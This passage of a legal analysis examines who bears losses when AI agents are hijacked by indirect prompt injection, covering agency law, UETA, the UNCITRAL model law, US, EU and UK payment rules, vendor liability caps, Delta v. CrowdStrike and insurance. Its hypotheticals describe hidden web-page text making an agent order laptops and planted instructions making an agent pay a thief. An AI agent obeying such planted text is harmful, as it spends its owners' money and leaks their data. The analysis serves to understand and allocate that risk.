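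In January 2026, NIST asked for public comments on agent security, including indirect prompt injection. The next month it announced an initiative to develop standards for AI agents. These publications create no duty, but they could be used against an integrator that tests only against old attacks or chooses a model with a known poor security record.

### Using a breached duty in a private claim

A customer with a direct right to compensation, as under the GDPR, can base a claim on the security breach itself. Other victims have to use the breached rule to support another kind of claim.

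The burned resident can rely on the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective if it breaks a relevant safety rule. A missing temperature limit might breach the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to reduce the impact of incidents. But the Act's main requirements apply only to products placed on the market or substantially modified from December 2027. Until then, the resident must usually prove the defect another way.

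National law may also allow claims for compensation. Under section 823(2) of Germany's Civil Code, for example, a person who breaks a law intended to protect others may have to compensate the people it protects. Courts have yet to decide whether the CRA is such a law. If it is, the firm in the invoice case could argue that the integrator owes it compensation for financial losses that ordinary German negligence law does not cover. From December 2027, consumer organisations will also be able to bring collective actions over CRA breaches that harm consumers.

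Many American states have a similar rule, negligence per se, under which breaking a law can establish carelessness if the law exists to protect people like the victim from that type of harm. Courts disagree about whether the FTC Act is specific enough to support such a claim. In litigation over the Equifax data breach, a federal court in Georgia allowed one to proceed in 2019, but other courts have refused. Even where breaking the law does not establish carelessness, a jury may be able to consider it as evidence.

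Under Article 17(4) of the CRA, the "mere act of notification" does not increase a manufacturer's liability, but reporting an attack may still lead to lawsuits. A claimant can rely on the underlying facts and may first learn of them from the manufacturer's notice to affected users.

In Ohio, a business has a defence to certain negligence claims over a data breach if its written security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. An Ohio firm that followed such a framework when it limited its AI agent's access could defeat its customers' negligence claims even if a thief used the agent to obtain their records.

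## Who bears the loss from a payment or contract the agent was tricked into

Good security practice may protect a firm from its customers' claims, but it does not recover money the agent has sent or cancel an order it has placed. Who bears those losses depends largely on authority, meaning whether the law treats the agent's act as its owner's.

Suppose the firm in the invoice case also lets its agent buy office supplies, and hidden text on a web page makes the agent order $20,000 of laptops. The seller may have planted the text, or the seller may be innocent and a thief may have planted it to have the laptops delivered to the thief's address.

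### Whether the order binds the firm

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal. Software cannot agree to anything, so the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed the AI authorised the AI's actions. Actual authority covers what the principal has expressly or implicitly told the agent to do. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do because of the principal's own words or conduct.

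The firm never gave the agent actual authority to buy the laptops, but an innocent seller could rely on apparent authority, especially if it had filled the same agent's orders for months. The firm's internal spending rules may not protect it, as Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* warns, because the seller has never seen them. A seller that planted the text that tricked the agent cannot reasonably believe that the firm wanted the laptops.

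The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute on electronic contracts, is law in every state except New York. Under section 14, software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. The official comments treat the software as a tool of the person who uses it, but allow that person to show fraud or forgery. The firm therefore cannot escape the contract merely because no human approved the order, but it can argue that a stranger was directing the agent.

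Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* finds a weakness in how the comments derive the intention to make a contract from the "programming and use of the machine". This approach assumes that the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing, but when an attacker hijacks the agent, neither wants the result.

Section 10(2) lets an individual undo a transaction made in error if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats this as a significant protection for people whose agents make unwanted deals, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads it similarly. But the section covers a person's error in using someone else's software, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. The official comment leaves errors by the software itself to other rules. The firm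 is not an individual anyway, so it would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party that made a serious mistake can usually cancel the contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken party bore the risk. A dishonest seller that tricked the agent caused the mistake. An innocent seller might have reason to know of it if a three-person firm suddenly ordered forty laptops for delivery to an unfamiliar address.

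### The UN model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it deals with this problem more directly than UETA does. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they don't, it attributes an action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

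The firm could argue that the thief was the one using the agent to order laptops. UNCITRAL's guide gives this some support, because it lists control over the system and benefit from the action among the relevant factors. However, the optional Article 8 deals with unexpected actions that the law has already attributed to a party, and the guide includes those resulting from "third-party interference". The drafters therefore seem to have assumed that a manipulated system's actions would normally still be attributed to its owner.

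Article 8 then prevents the other party from relying on the action if two conditions are met:

1. The owner could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it.

The first condition concerns the particular action, here an order for forty laptops. A seller might argue that everyone now expects prompt injection, but knowing that attacks happen is not the same as expecting that order.

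| Seller | Likely position in the United States | Position under Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted the text | The firm can cancel | The seller cannot rely on the order |
| Innocent, but should have noticed the mistake | The firm can probably cancel | The seller cannot rely on an order the firm could not reasonably have expected |
| Innocent, with no reason for suspicion | The order probably binds the firm | The seller can rely on the order |

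The firm can lose its right to cancel if it ratifies the purchase, which means accepting the benefit of an unauthorised act after learning about it. If the laptops arrive at the firm's own office and the firm starts using them, it will have to pay.

English law has less guidance on these points, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harm leaves out contract formation, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes. Lawyers in common-law countries also disagree about how far a user's intention extends to terms that software sets itself. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the view that vague instructions to an algorithm may not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. If a court accepted this view, the firm might escape even an innocent seller's claim, which would make it risky to trade with anyone's agent.

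### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held a business responsible for its software's mistake in a case with no attacker. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

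The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. The airline had also chosen to offer the chatbot to customers, and Moffatt had no reason to doubt its answer. *Moffatt* is therefore good authority against a business blaming its software, but it does not make the business liable for everything the software outputs. A customer who planted text to make the chatbot promise a free flight would have no comparable claim.

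### The firm's bank and the $48,000

The thief has no right to keep the $48,000, but the firm will want to recover it from someone who can still pay. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code determines whether that can be the firm's bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that every state has adopted it in substantially the same form. UETA does not apply to these transfers. Under New York's version, a court would consider three issues in order:

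1. **Authority.** If the firm authorised the payment order, or agency law makes the order binding on it, the firm bears the loss.
2. **Security procedure.** If the order was unauthorised, the bank must still show that it followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith and obeyed the firm's recorded instructions. If it cannot, it must refund the money.
3. **Source of the order.** If the bank succeeds, the firm can recover only by proving that the order did not come, even indirectly, from someone it had trusted with payments or someone who got into its payment systems.

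The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) sets out the first two rules. According to course materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law (2025), the bank owes no refund if the order was either authorised or effective under the security procedure.

The firm has a reasonable argument on authority, but the bank's security procedure will usually defeat it. The agent logs in with the firm's real credentials, so the payment passes the bank's checks. The firm could argue that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. A court would consider what the firm had asked for, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks use. A $48,000 payment to a new account would look unusual if the firm rarely paid anyone more than $5,000.

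The firm is in a much worse position if it refused the bank's offer to phone about new payees. The law treats the weaker procedure as reasonable if the firm turned down a suitable one and expressly agreed in a record to accept the consequences. The firm can also protect itself with recorded instructions, such as telling the bank not to pay a new supplier more than $5,000 without calling a named employee. Since 3 June 2026, New York's wording has referred to a "record" instead of a written document, which makes clear that an electronic record is enough.

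To recover from the bank under New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the firm must prove that the order did not come from anyone who "obtained access to transmitting facilities of the customer". But if it sued the thief for hacking, it would argue the opposite, that the thief entered its systems through the agent. The bank could also argue that the employee who put the agent in charge of payments had indirectly caused the order. The firm's lack of fault makes no difference, so it will probably bear the loss unless the bank failed to follow its own procedure.

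The victim is even less likely to recover the loss from the bank that received the money. In the Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a metal fabricator sent payments to a fraudster after receiving an email that seemed to come from its steel supplier. The name on the payments did not match the account number. The court held that the recipient's bank could rely on the number because it had no actual knowledge of the mismatch, according to Woods Rogers' *Depository Institution Not Liable in ACH Fraud Case*.

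### A consumer who gave the agent access

Suppose instead that a consumer's home agent pays a false $2,000 repair bill. If the money leaves an American bank account electronically, other than by wire transfer, Regulation E normally applies. It protects consumers against transfers that another person initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. But it does not cover a transfer by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The definition of an access device, reprinted in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, includes a card, a code or any other means of access to the account, so a password saved in the agent would count.

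Goodwin considers it largely settled that a consumer who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. That makes sense when an agent books an inconvenient flight, but is less convincing when a thief takes control of the agent. The exception that makes the consumer responsible refers to a *person*, and the consumer never gave the password to the thief. If the agent is only a tool, the thief arguably initiated the transfer without authority, and the consumer should get the money back.

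The bank would answer that the consumer gave the password to the integrator, which counts as a person for this purpose, and that the integrator's system made the transfer. This answer is stronger if the integrator stores the password and runs the agent on its own servers. If the software and password stay on the consumer's computer, the bank would struggle to identify another person who received the password.

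Regulation Z, which governs credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. A consumer can still dispute a purchase if the goods never arrive or are not as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. That could help a consumer whose agent paid a fake shop, although the shop's payment processor may have to absorb the loss if the thief has disappeared.

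Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on agent payments. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. Compliance can protect a company from network penalties, but it does not prevent a user from suing. The outcome of a lawsuit may depend on the records, which could show that the user approved a grocery order but the agent paid a stranger.

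### Whether fooling the agent deceives the customer

EU and UK payment rules distinguish between an unauthorised payment and one that a fraudster tricked the customer into making. A payment is authorised only if the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a customer who acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent, for example with passwords, can lose this protection. If the bank did not require strong authentication, such as a password plus a code from the customer's phone, the customer generally pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

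If the customer did consent, the UK protects them more than the EU does. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The scheme covers up to £85,000 per claim for domestic payments by consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. If the firm in the invoice case were British and that small, its $48,000 loss would fall within the limit. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 to make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but this would not cover a false repair bill.

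The British scheme applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer" into transferring money. A bank might therefore argue that the payment was authorised, because the agent consented for the customer, but falls outside the scheme, because the fraudster deceived only the agent. If both arguments succeeded, the customer would get no refund under either set of rules.

It is inconsistent to argue that the agent's consent counts as the customer's but that a trick played on the agent does not count as one played on the customer. If the agent is too separate from the customer for the trick to count, its consent should not bind the customer either. Courts have not settled the point. David Tilbury of Pinsent Masons says there is no guidance on how to allocate liability when an AI agent is involved.

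The customer's case is simplest if they looked at the false bill and approved the payment on their phone, because the thief then deceived a person directly. That approval makes the payment more clearly authorised, which weakens the customer's claim under the American and EU rules but strengthens their claim for reimbursement in the UK.

### Contracts with the integrator and the vendor

If the bank does not refund the payment, the firm's next claim is against the integrator. Goodwin thinks the real risk lies here, because payment law does not determine whether the user or the company supplying the agent bears the loss. That depends on the contract and on evidence of what the user authorised. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also expects contracts to be the main way of allocating AI liability within the supply chain, according to A&O Shearman.

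Vendors' standard terms offer little protection against a hijacked agent. The table compares terms that two vendors published in 2025.

| Terms | Main cap on the vendor's liability | Promise to cover claims against the customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business services | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property claims |
| Anthropic, commercial services | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property claims |
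| OpenAI, consumer services | Fees paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | None |

An indemnity is a promise to cover legal claims against someone else. The indemnities that model vendors give business customers would help an integrator if an author sued over copied text, but not if a bank customer lost money to planted instructions. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Public warnings about prompt injection also help the vendor, which can point out that the integrator knew the risk when it connected the model to a payment system.

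Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices went further, disclaiming responsibility for what the products did and requiring users to cover claims arising from their use. Under such terms, a consumer whose agent was hijacked could in theory owe money to the company that supplied it, though a court might refuse to enforce a hidden or extremely unfair term.

A&O Shearman describes companies between the vendor and the final customer as the "squeezed middle". Suppose the integrator has promised the firm up to $250,000 for security failures, but paid its model vendor only $30,000 in fees over the past year. After the $300,000 loss in the invoice case, the losses would fall as follows:

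- The firm recovers $250,000 and bears $50,000.
- The vendor pays the integrator at most $30,000, even if the model was mainly at fault.
- The integrator bears at least $220,000.

The integrator could reduce its exposure by offering the firm the same low cap, but customers with bargaining power will resist. English law also requires many exclusions in standard business terms to be reasonable, and prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A court could strike down the integrator's exclusion while the vendor's cap remains valid under another country's law.

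Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between businesses and vendors, such as these, do not bind consumers or regulators. Customers whose records leaked can still sue the business under data protection law or in negligence. An indemnity only lets the business recover the cost from the integrator afterwards, and it is worthless if the integrator has no money.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A contract's cap on liability may not hold if the supplier was extremely careless. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars.

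Delta sued in Georgia, where a contract generally cannot excuse gross negligence, meaning a failure to take even slight care. It alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. In May 2025, a Fulton County Superior Court judge allowed the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. That early ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or owed more than the cap.

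The argument would be harder for a victim of prompt injection to make. A vendor that tests its models against attacks and publishes the results has taken more than slight care, even if the attacks still succeed. An integrator would be more exposed to the argument if it removed the approval step for new payees in an update and never tested the result. An integrator can also put part of the blame on the thief, whereas Delta's case involved a mistake by the supplier alone.

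### Whether insurance pays

Insurance may matter more to the firm than any of these claims, because it can pay even if nobody else is liable. The $48,000 loss would normally come under a crime policy. Many such policies have separate cover for computer fraud, such as a hacker transferring money, and for social engineering, in which a criminal deceives an employee into sending money.

Social engineering cover, which seems the most relevant insurance, often requires an employee to have relied on a false instruction in good faith. In the invoice case, no employee saw the instruction. Some policies also require someone to confirm new bank details by phone, which the agent did not do. The firm could ask its insurer to extend the policy wording to automated systems.

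Computer fraud insurance can fail to cover a loss when an employee decided to make the payment. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a federal appeals court refused cover after a false email led employees to pay a fraudster, partly because the employees' decisions came between the email and the loss. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), another appeals court allowed recovery after fraudsters manipulated how an email system displayed the sender. A claim should be easier when an agent is hijacked, because no employee's decision comes between the planted text and the payment.

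The insurer could still argue that nobody hacked the firm's system. In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), New York's highest court held that cover for fraudulent entry of data applied to losses caused by hackers, not by authorised users who submitted false medical claims. The insurer could compare the thief to those users, because anyone may send the firm an invoice. The firm would reply that it never authorised the thief to give its agent commands.

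A cyber policy is the most likely to cover the other losses, since such policies commonly pay for responding to a leak and restoring data. It could pay much of the $240,000 and the $12,000, less any deductible. Shumaker warns that insurers may examine how a company controlled access to its systems. A firm that told its insurer that a person approved every payment, when the agent could pay without approval, might lose its coverage.

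General liability insurance covers claims that a business injured someone or damaged their property, so it would ordinarily help an integrator facing a claim from the burned resident. But in January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, which it defines to include systems that can create text or code. That exclusion would probably apply to a home agent that turns up the heating by generating a command. If the integrator's insurer has added it, the resident's compensation may depend on how much money the integrator has.
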